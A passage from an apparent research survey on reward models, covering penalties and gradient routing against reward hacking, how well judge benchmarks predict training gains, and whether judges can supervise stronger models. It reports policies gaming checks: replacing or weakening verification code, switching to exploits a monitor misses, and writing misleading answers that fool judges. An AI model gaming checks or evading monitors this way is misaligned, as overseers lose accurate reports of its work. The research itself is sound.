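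Retraining works only if the source of the new labels detects the new exploit. In Liu's experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave the misleading answers high scores, so fresh labels from it would have made things worse by teaching the judge to do the same. People would have noticed that the answers did not do what the user had asked, but they can read only a small sample.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) updates a written list of penalties for known exploits instead of the judge's weights. The judge checks each answer against this list. A language model rejects any proposed penalty that overlaps with an existing one, since an answer could otherwise be penalized twice for the same flaw. A readable list has the same advantage as a rubric, but an exploit must be noticed and described before it can be added.

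The size of the correction matters too. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a prompt, two of them trick a weak judge into giving a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The two exploits have an advantage of 1.73 each and the others −0.58. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) works out what happens when a stronger verifier catches both exploits:

| New reward for the two exploits | Their advantage | Effect of training |
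|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | Exploits become more likely, as before |
| 0 | 0 | No change |
| −1 | −1.73 | Exploits become less likely |

Halving the reward has no effect here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also halves. Correcting the reward to 0 stops reinforcing the exploit but doesn't discourage it. If some answers in the group had earned their reward without exploiting the judge, a reward of 0 would be enough to discourage the exploits. The numbers in the table also depend on the verifier checking every answer the weak judge accepted, which is expensive.

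Penalties can create new targets for the policy to exploit, as the copying experiment showed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore cancels any positive reward from the preference judge when a check detects a known exploit. Passing a check earns nothing extra, so the policy can't raise its reward by optimizing for the check.

Some ways of applying a penalty could also teach the policy to evade detection. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes monitors that check a policy's internal activations for signs of reward hacking, and a penalty, based on their output, that is added directly to the training loss. The gradient then passes through the monitors into the policy's weights, so training could lower the penalty by changing those activations without changing the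 behaviour. The monitors stay fixed during training, so they can't adapt.

### Confining what the policy learns from exploits

Even a penalty that affects only the reward can push the policy towards undetected exploits. In a small example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a policy earned a bonus for adding any of four emphatic words to answers about colours, but the monitor recognised only three. When the developers penalised those three, the policy learned to use the fourth, writing that a banana is "indeed" yellow.

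GRAFT controls which parameters each answer updates and leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to a frozen model. Answers that the monitor flags update only the "forget" adapter, and all other answers update both adapters. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The policy gets no extra reward for hiding an exploit from the monitor, because detection does not lower the reward.

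The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both a solution and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing one of the puzzle's rules from the check, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

With a penalty for detected cheating, the policy stopped cheating in the way the monitor could detect, but it removed a rule from the check in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the policy was honest. With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, always in ways the monitor could detect, and almost never after the developers deleted the forget adapter. Its success rate on puzzles that allowed no cheating was about 16 points higher than before training. Updating both adapters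 on every answer and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so most of the effect came from the routing.

GRAFT probably worked so well here because the detected exploit already earned full reward, so the policy could gain little by finding another. In some smaller tests, the policy used undetected exploits throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the adapter had learned something common to detected and undetected exploits, but call their evidence weak. The method can fail when the two kinds have too little in common.

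The method has other limitations. Policies trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than policies trained with a penalty, partly because useful skills can end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. If the policy starts to cheat in every answer, it stops producing honest answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules. Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works when the monitor is a language model that the policy can mislead.

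GRAFT needs a monitor that catches some examples of cheating, but the monitor doesn't have to catch every kind. A forum post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, tried to avoid labelled examples by initializing one adapter with a direction in the model's activations that represents cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, compared with nearly all of it when using labelled examples.

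## Do benchmark scores show which judge is good to train with?

The surest way to find out how well a judge works for training is to train a policy with it, but that is expensive. Most developers therefore choose a judge by its ranking accuracy, the share of benchmark answer pairs that it orders correctly. This measure counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally and ignores how far apart the judge's scores are.

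### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a policy writes four answers whose true quality is 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be compared in six pairs. Judge A swaps the two worst answers in its ranking, judge B swaps the two best, and judge C ranks the second-best answer last.

| Judge | Its order, from worst to best | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the answer it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5 of 6 | 4 |
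| B | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| C | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

A and B are equally accurate, but only A picks the best answer. C picks it too, despite being less accurate than B.

Even a judge that ranks every pair correctly makes reinforcement learning slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of those scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

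The variance also depends on the policy. A judge that separates nonsense from competent answers but scores all competent answers alike would improve a weak policy faster than a strong one. Razin and colleagues prove that the best judge to train with can differ between policies, which a single benchmark ranking can't show.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify a judge's errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, the push that training gives to an answer is

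push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

A common answer with a fairly good score can therefore get a stronger push than a rare answer with an excellent one. One of their simulations has a best answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and three bad ones with −1. The table shows the push at the start of training, first with the true rewards and then with a judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

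| Answer | Starting probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and got stuck there. With the wrong score, it moved straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues sort errors as follows:

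- **Harmful errors** give a bad answer too high a score. If it scores above the best answer, the result can be reward hacking. If it gets only a middling score but is common, the policy can still stall on it.
- **Harmless errors** involve answers that score below the policy's average, which training makes less likely anyway, or answers that the policy hardly ever writes.
- **Helpful errors** give a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one.

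Judge A's error is harmless if the two answers it swaps both score below the average. Judge B's error is harmful because it favours the second-best answer. Judge C gives that answer a low score, which could help if the policy writes it often.

The claim about rare answers is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which overrated answers grew from 0.1% to 96% of a policy's output, because Shang and colleagues' proof covers a limited training time and the calculation described the end point of training. The longer the training, the rarer an answer must be for errors about it to stay negligible.

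The proof about helpful errors assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and answers that have nothing in common. When the mediocre and best answers are similar enough, penalising the mediocre one can keep the policy from ever reaching the best.

Still, Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one much easier for it than the other. When they gave half the reward for each instruction, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. When they rewarded only answers that followed both, the model could learn both, but in one such setting it learned neither in about half the runs.

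### Harm-aware accuracy

The classification suggests a more forgiving way to score a judge. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if

r(worse answer) < r(better answer)

Harm-aware accuracy counts it as acceptable if

r(worse answer) < max(r(better answer), average score of the policy's own answers)

Shang and colleagues estimate that average from ten answers per prompt. If the judges in the example give scores from 1 to 4 and the policy's average is 2.5, judge A's harm-aware accuracy is 100%, while B and C both get 83%. The measure now separates A from B, but C still scores no higher than B.

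To test it, the team trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 scalar judges. They used a different judge, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.14 for ordinary accuracy and 0.29 for harm-aware accuracy. With only 13 judges, either figure could easily arise by chance. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy is more believable because it recurred with most of the policies, on a second dataset and with other evaluators.

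These figures come from the prompts used to train the policy, and the choice of prompts mattered. With ordinary accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 questions instead, the correlation for the same policy was −0.24. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has the highest RewardBench 2 leaderboard score of these judges but produced the second-smallest improvement. The second-largest came from RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest accuracy on the RewardBench 2 questions. Part of this may reflect how closely each judge resembles ArmoRM rather than how useful it is for training.

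### Predicting best-of-n selection

Benchmarks predict best-of-n selection fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that judges with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger gains when they selected a policy's answers to code and mathematics problems. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 judges each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests. The judges' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

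Two choices probably helped produce such a high figure. The judges ranged from poor to excellent, which makes them easier to rank. The policy was also deliberately weak, because answers from stronger policies differed too little in quality to reveal much about a judge.

Frick and colleagues tested PPE with a method that falls between selection and reinforcement learning. Nine judges each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team paired the answer the judge scored highest with another of the 16, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. The policy did not generate new answers during training, so training had little chance of exposing a judge's weaknesses.

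Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best policy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, so the best would be expected to beat the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored below the untrained model's 1,178, but within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues report that PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with these results, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively. A judge's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. But with only nine judges, the true correlation for PPE could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many metrics on the same nine judges, so the best metric probably looks better than it is.

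### Predicting reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 judges, five of which are in the table. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their scores can be compared only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tests before training.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
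| Built on the policy's own starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same base, less accurate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same base, trained on reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same base, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The judge with the highest benchmark score was the best at selecting answers but barely improved the policy. Judges built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO, gave poor results despite good scores. Nine judges had neither of these mismatches and no reversed labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7.

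Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 judges. Without the three judges trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72, because the mismatched judges happened to have high benchmark scores. The benchmark scores were therefore useful for identifying the very bad judges but misleading about the rest. Other benchmarks would not have helped much, since these judges' scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's checked answers all had correlations of at least 0.95 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

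Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring judge's recipe to train a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the high-scoring judge itself. Their evidence comes from a single starting policy. They also report the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that collapsed later in training could still appear successful.

For Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues tested six scalar judges in best-of-16 selection and PPO, using a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and downstream performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were better than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks, but they hardly support the paper's description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor. With six judges, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

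The benchmark identified the best of the six judges, but the least accurate one, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both uses. The PPO results varied widely. One policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society, on which the untrained model scored 0.14. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, which may have contributed to this variation.

### Why the two uses differ

Best-of-n selection resembles the benchmark task. The policy stays fixed, and the judge only has to rank a good answer first. RewardBench 2 tests almost the same skill by having a judge pick the good answer out of four.

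A judge's random errors matter less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection, while its systematic errors matter more. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and errs at random. In best-of-2 selection, the user gets the worse answer 40% of the time. In training, the errors largely cancel over thousands of prompts, so the policy still moves in the right direction, though more slowly. This may be why Malik and colleagues' mediocre judges trained policies as well as their good ones did.

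A systematic error, such as always preferring an answer that contains a certain phrase, does little harm in selection while the phrase is rare, but in training it can lead to reward hacking.

### A more informative test

A better test would use answers from the policy the developer intends to train. *RLAnything* (2026) gives an example in which the policy attempts each computer-use task 16 times. Checks of the final result label overall success, and a stronger model labels the individual steps. The same answers also show how widely the judge's scores are spread for that policy.

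Testing a judge only on the untrained policy's answers would miss errors that appear later, so a developer would need to repeat the test on new answers during training. Accuracy did not distinguish the two R-Align judges, which had opposite effects on their policies. Regularly comparing a judge's scores with an outside measure would show when they begin to diverge.

That outside measure has to be independent of the judge, or it may give high scores to the same bad answers, as gpt-oss-120b did with misleading ones. Frick and colleagues' human voters are the most independent evaluators in these studies, though people have biases too.

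### Why static benchmarks are still useful

Running a static benchmark takes far less computing than training a policy with PPO. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a judge with 8 billion parameters, while each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, more than 5,000 times as much computing. Running PPO with each of the about 120 judges they trained at that size would have taken some 92,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 55,000 they used for the whole project. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends testing both the judge and the policy, since testing the judge allows quick iteration and testing the policy measures what the developer wants.

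Benchmarks can also reveal serious failures that other measures miss. When Shang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with InternLM2-1.8B as the judge, the policy's average reward from ArmoRM fell by 1.9, while that of the 3-billion-parameter policy rose by 0.2 with the same judge. The judge's accuracy on the training prompts was an unremarkable 82.8%, but its RewardBench 2 score was only 39.0.

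A strict cut-off would also have excluded useful judges. RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower on RewardBench 2, at 30.6, but training with it improved both Llama policies. A developer is better off using the benchmark to remove only the worst judges, then comparing the rest in short training runs with the intended policy.

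## Can a judge keep up with stronger models?

A judge that works well with today's policy may do worse with the next one. Its training data contain answers from the models available at the time, and stronger models make different mistakes. Collecting new labels can solve this only if annotators can recognise those mistakes.

### How judges age

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured this ageing on competition mathematics, where a program can label the answers. They used strength as a stand-in for age. The "older" models solved about 25% of the problems and the "newer" ones about 45%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong solution from the same model. They trained separate judges on older and newer answers, using judgments written by GPT-4o, and made three comparisons:

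- **Newer answers:** how well does a judge trained on older answers assess newer ones?
- **Older answers:** how well does a judge trained on newer answers assess older ones?
- **Unseen questions:** does a judge do worse on questions that were not in its training data?

The table gives both-order accuracy on unseen questions, in percent, for judges trained with DPO. In the last column, the judge was trained on older answers, then for one more round on newer ones.

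| Base model | Answers judged | Untrained | Trained on older | Trained on newer | Older, then newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Older | 30.8 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| | Newer | 27.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Older | 33.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| | Newer | 29.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | Older | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
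| | Newer | 38.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |

Judges trained on older answers lost 1.6 to 5.5 points of accuracy when they moved to newer ones. But untrained models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so much of the drop occurs because newer answers are harder to judge. To isolate the effect of the training data, we can compare judges on the same newer answers. Those trained on newer answers scored higher than those trained on older ones by 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO, 4.0 to 7.6 with SFT and DPO combined, and only 0.3 to 2.0 with SFT alone. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges benefit more from fresh data under DPO, and cite a gain of 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge. But their accuracy figures show a gain of 4.4 points for that judge, and the largest gain, 7.0 points, is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

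Replacing an old judge with a new one reduces performance on older answers only slightly, if at all. New judges trained with DPO ranged from 2.3 points worse to 0.7 points better, and those trained with SFT were 1.6 to 3.3 points worse.

Updating an existing judge worked less well than training a new one. The updated judges were still about 4 points behind the new ones on newer answers, and the Ministral judge did not improve at all. Singh and colleagues nonetheless describe this continual training as a balanced compromise. The update lasted about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge, so a longer update might close the gap.

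Unseen questions caused the largest drops in score. The 24-billion-parameter DPO judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on new answers to its training questions and 69.7% on unseen questions. The untrained model scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen questions were no harder. The judge had probably memorised facts about particular problems, such as their solutions. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate it, even if the answers are new.

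Retraining was easy in this study because a program could label the newer answers. Searching for a judge's errors in advance, as REFORM does, reduces the need for retraining only if it finds the kinds of error the next model will make.

### Work that annotators cannot check

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of error in judges. Label error comes from the limits of human judgment, and generalisation error comes from what the judge learns from the labels.

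Suppose an AI agent has to calculate a town's average daily rainfall from a year of sensor data in which a fifth of the days have no reading. One answer leaves those days out and includes a warning in its report that the average is uncertain. The other counts them as zero in its code, which makes the average 20% too low, and includes no warning in its report. The annotators see the reports but not the code, and 80% of them prefer the second answer.

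A majority vote of three annotators would make this worse, because it picks the wrong answer 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry judge trained on the individual labels learns to score the wrong answer higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If a policy then maximises that score with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of the hidden error rise by a factor of exp(13.9), or about a million.

Letting the judge read the code does not solve the problem as long as the labels come from people who could not read it. A judge that found the error and chose the careful answer would contradict 80% of the labels, so training would discourage that choice. Random labelling errors on checkable work average out over many pairs, but these errors do not, because they all favour the same kind of answer.

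Generalisation error can occur even when every label is right. If the annotators had read the code and chosen the careful answer, the judge might still have learned that warnings make a report better, and would then favour reports with needless ones. Training on more varied pairs could correct that, but adding labels from annotators who see only the reports would strengthen the wrong preference.

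AISI lists training judges under partial information as a research problem, along with cases where annotators can see everything but lack time to work through it. It also warns that developers who fix each exploit they notice may leave the hardest ones to notice in place.

### Judges that gather evidence

One approach is to give the judge more information than the annotators had. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that can search Wikipedia, research papers on arXiv and medical literature on PubMed before it compares two long answers.

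They built 27,000 training pairs without annotators. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as better. The judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, learned through GRPO with the reward

R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + (0.5 × tool score, only if the verdict is correct)

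The tool score rewards choosing the right database for the question. Without it, the judge stopped searching and guessed from its training. When Hu and colleagues gave the tool score even for wrong verdicts, the judge searched far too much, so the judge itself was reward hacking.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on 2,000 new pairs made in the same way.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
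|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 54.2 | – |
| RM-R1, trained further on the same 27,000 pairs | 68.0 | – |
| OpenReward, 7 billion | – | 91.3 |

Search helped all three general models, but the 91.3% probably overstates how well OpenReward checks facts. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the labelled answer in only 36% of the medical pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. So it usually preferred the answers written without a document, perhaps because they were fuller or better written. A judge trained on such pairs can learn to recognise the style of answers based on a document. Training on the same pairs raised RM-R1's score by 14 points even though it had no access to evidence, so the pairs must contain such clues.

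OpenReward's lead was smaller on benchmarks built by others. It averaged 78.5% on PandaLM's test set and RewardBench, compared with 78.1% for RRM-7B, a reasoning judge that cannot search. In a small human evaluation, three raters scored OpenReward's judgments 2.83 out of 3 for factual accuracy and RM-R1's 1.73.

Search also fails when no source contains the answer. In the rainfall example, the judge would need to run the code, and someone would have to provide training labels that reward it for acting on the result.

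### Judges that learn from their own judgments

Another response is to train the judge on data it produces itself, without human annotators. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of answers in which one was expected to be better. In each round, they had the current judge write judgments of these pairs, then trained the next version on the judgments that reached the expected verdict. This raised the judge's overall RewardBench score but lowered its score on the benchmark's easy chat questions. Wang and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because the training pairs concentrated on harder cases.

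This process still relies on pairs in which one answer is worse by design, so the judge can learn only about flaws that its developers know how to produce on purpose. Repeated rounds may also amplify the starting model's biases, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) removes that anchor as well. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays three roles:

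1. As the actor, it writes several answers to a prompt.
2. As the judge, it writes several judgments of each answer. Their scores determine which answers the actor should prefer.
3. As the meta-judge, it compares two judgments of the same answer and decides which one follows the scoring rubric better.

DPO then trains the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgments. The meta-judge sees each pair of judgments in both orders, and a formula like the one for chess ratings turns its choices into scores (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*). The method also needs a correction for length, because otherwise the answers keep getting longer.

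The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Its judgments also correlated better with those of people and of GPT-4. However, language models decide the winners on both tests, so the win rates could partly reflect preferences the models share.

If the judge treats a missing reading as no rain, the meta-judge does too, because they are the same model. The meta-judge can catch a judgment that contradicts itself or ignores the rubric, but it has no independent evidence about the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. Silva and colleagues cite a test in which meta-judging modestly reduced position bias but was otherwise about as biased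 as a single judge.

### Critics trained alongside the policy

A judge can also adapt during training to the model it assesses. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, did this with a critic, which suggests improvements instead of giving a verdict. They first found that larger models write better-looking critiques, but these do not reliably help a given policy improve its answers, since even a correct suggestion is useless if the policy cannot carry it out.

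Their critic and policy both start from Qwen3-8B, and training alternates between them for three rounds:

1. The policy answers a prompt, the critic writes four critiques, and the policy revises its answer once for each.
2. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the original answer, the critique and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique found a real weakness, the policy followed it, and that aspect improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores.
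3. The updated critic helps the policy revise more answers. DPO trains the policy to prefer the revisions that improved on the originals.

The table shows the policy's score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, after training with different critics.

| Critic used to produce the revisions | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, not trained as a critic | 75.4 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic, trained once | 76.0 |
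| 8-billion-parameter critic, trained in alternation with the policy | 76.7 |

Both trained critics used the same number of prompts, so the last gain does not come from more data. The gain is small, and the paper does not measure how much scores vary between training runs. But human raters preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the other on 5.

The critiques also helped more when they were written for the specific answer and the critic was trained for the specific policy. When Kim and colleagues tested the critic without training the policy, its critiques improved answers by 2.8 points, while critiques of other answers improved them by 0.6. A critic trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the trained Qwen policy's score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for a critic trained for that policy.

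The critic keeps up with the policy, but the judge that rewards the critic stays fixed. RM-NLHF, by contrast, updated its second model as its judge changed. The fixed judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave high scores to misleading answers in Liu's experiment, so a critic could learn to recommend that kind of text. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 200 sets of four critiques, it chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b in 89.5% of them. This makes it less likely that the choices reflect a quirk of one judge, but both could share an error. The fixed judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so the experiment does not show what happens when the policy is the stronger model.

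### Weak labels and consistency

The last response assumes that a strong model has already learned more than its supervisors know and only needs to apply it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising more capable AI. The strong models often became more accurate than the models that had labelled their data, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation. But according to AISI, they also found that consistency-based methods often fail to provide a useful signal for reward models.

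Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the weak labels as well. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It maximises

U = α × (sum of log P(label | all other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

For preference pairs, a contradiction means saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The search works as follows:

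1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

With α = 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 29 points to U, while removing a contradiction adds at most 2. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, and why they needed the third step.

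The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels.

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Consistency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

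The last task is the closest to work that annotators cannot check. Five people reached 60% on it, while the model got almost 80% without any labels. In the third row, one person labeled each training pair for the human baseline, while the test labels came from a majority of four. The consistency labels therefore beat single-annotator labels, but they were not compared with the best human labels.

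Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs labelled this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so it is less certain that people would agree.

The method fails when the model is unlikely to produce the desired concept on its own. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. In the rainfall example, preferring the careful calculation and preferring the confident report could both give consistent labels, and the method would find whichever rule the model was more likely to produce. A developer would still need some trustworthy labels to tell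 which rule the method had found.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why consistency can work. Many sets of labels fit the available evidence, and the method selects the set the pretrained model can describe most briefly. This is a good choice if the pretrained model is close to the process that produces the true labels, but it does little to prevent errors where the model is confidently wrong.

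AISI points out that short questions have obvious variants whose answers must be consistent with the original answer. On a long task, such as designing an experiment, the model would have to work out itself which other questions matter. It is also unknown whether consistency within small groups of questions guarantees consistency overall, or whether this training could correct a model that starts out with harmful goals.

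### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a judge can supervise a model that is better than itself. The standard example is factorisation, since multiplying two primes takes far less work than finding them from their product. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the argument to creative work. A writer has to search a vast number of possible stories for one that is good and new, while a critic only has to assess a single story. The paper acknowledges that this judgment is approximate, so selecting by it raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee it.

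*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this view with data on very difficult mathematics. Three leading models checked the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they assessed correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so this result shows only that the models can find some of their own errors.

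Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier when many are correct, since a writer needs only one of them but a judge may have to rule on borderline cases. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing the expected results of software tests than at recognising which ones were correct. For factual knowledge, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a reliable advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

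*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against relying on this advantage. In the study, 15 models checked one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In their wrong solutions, weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned correctly from it, so the solution was still coherent.

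The judge rejects 68% of the weaker model's wrong solutions but only 17% of the stronger model's. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model. If the weaker model is right half the time, 74% of its accepted solutions are correct, so checking adds 24 points. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, checking raises the figure only to 81%. Part of the fall from 68% to 17% may come from wrong reference answers, because a stronger model is more likely to give the right answer in those cases and have it counted as an error.

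Using a larger judge helped little on solutions by strong models or on very hard problems, where GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, mistakes in the judges' own solutions caused 39% of the cases in which they rejected a correct solution. These judges were not trained for the task, and much stronger models now exist, but the important comparison is between the judge and the model it checks.

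*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that newer models' skill at writing proofs had a correlation of only 0.21 with their overall skill at checking proofs, but 0.78 with their ability to reject invalid ones. The sample has just 31 problems. If the pattern holds, a judge that is much worse than the policy at solving problems will mainly fail to catch errors, and catching errors is what a developer most needs it to do.

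To model how much extra judges can help, *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates errors in a blind spot that all the judges share from other errors. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, 30% of those errors lie in the blind spot, and each judge independently catches 80% of the others. One judge lets through errors in 10% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 4.4% of answers. Five judges reduce this to 3.0%, and adding more can't bring it below 3% because they all miss the errors in the blind spot.

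*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) takes the strongest position against learned judges, arguing that only formal checkers, such as those for proofs and programs, withstand unlimited optimisation, and that a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad limits how good a model can become. Its own simulation supports a weaker claim. When a judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, best-of-n selection gives a fraction ρ of the improvement a perfect judge would give. With ρ = 0.5, choosing the best of 16 answers improves quality by 0.88 standard deviations instead of 1.77, and the improvement keeps growing as n rises. The limit appears when the judge's errors are systematic and the policy can learn to produce answers that trigger them.

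Policies learn this, as in Liu's experiment, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. Neither Hard2Verify nor Zhou and colleagues trained the models against their checkers, so they measured ordinary mistakes, not ones that training had selected for being convincing. A stricter test would be to train a strong policy against a weaker judge on problems whose solutions only the experimenters know, then count the wrong answers the judge accepts.
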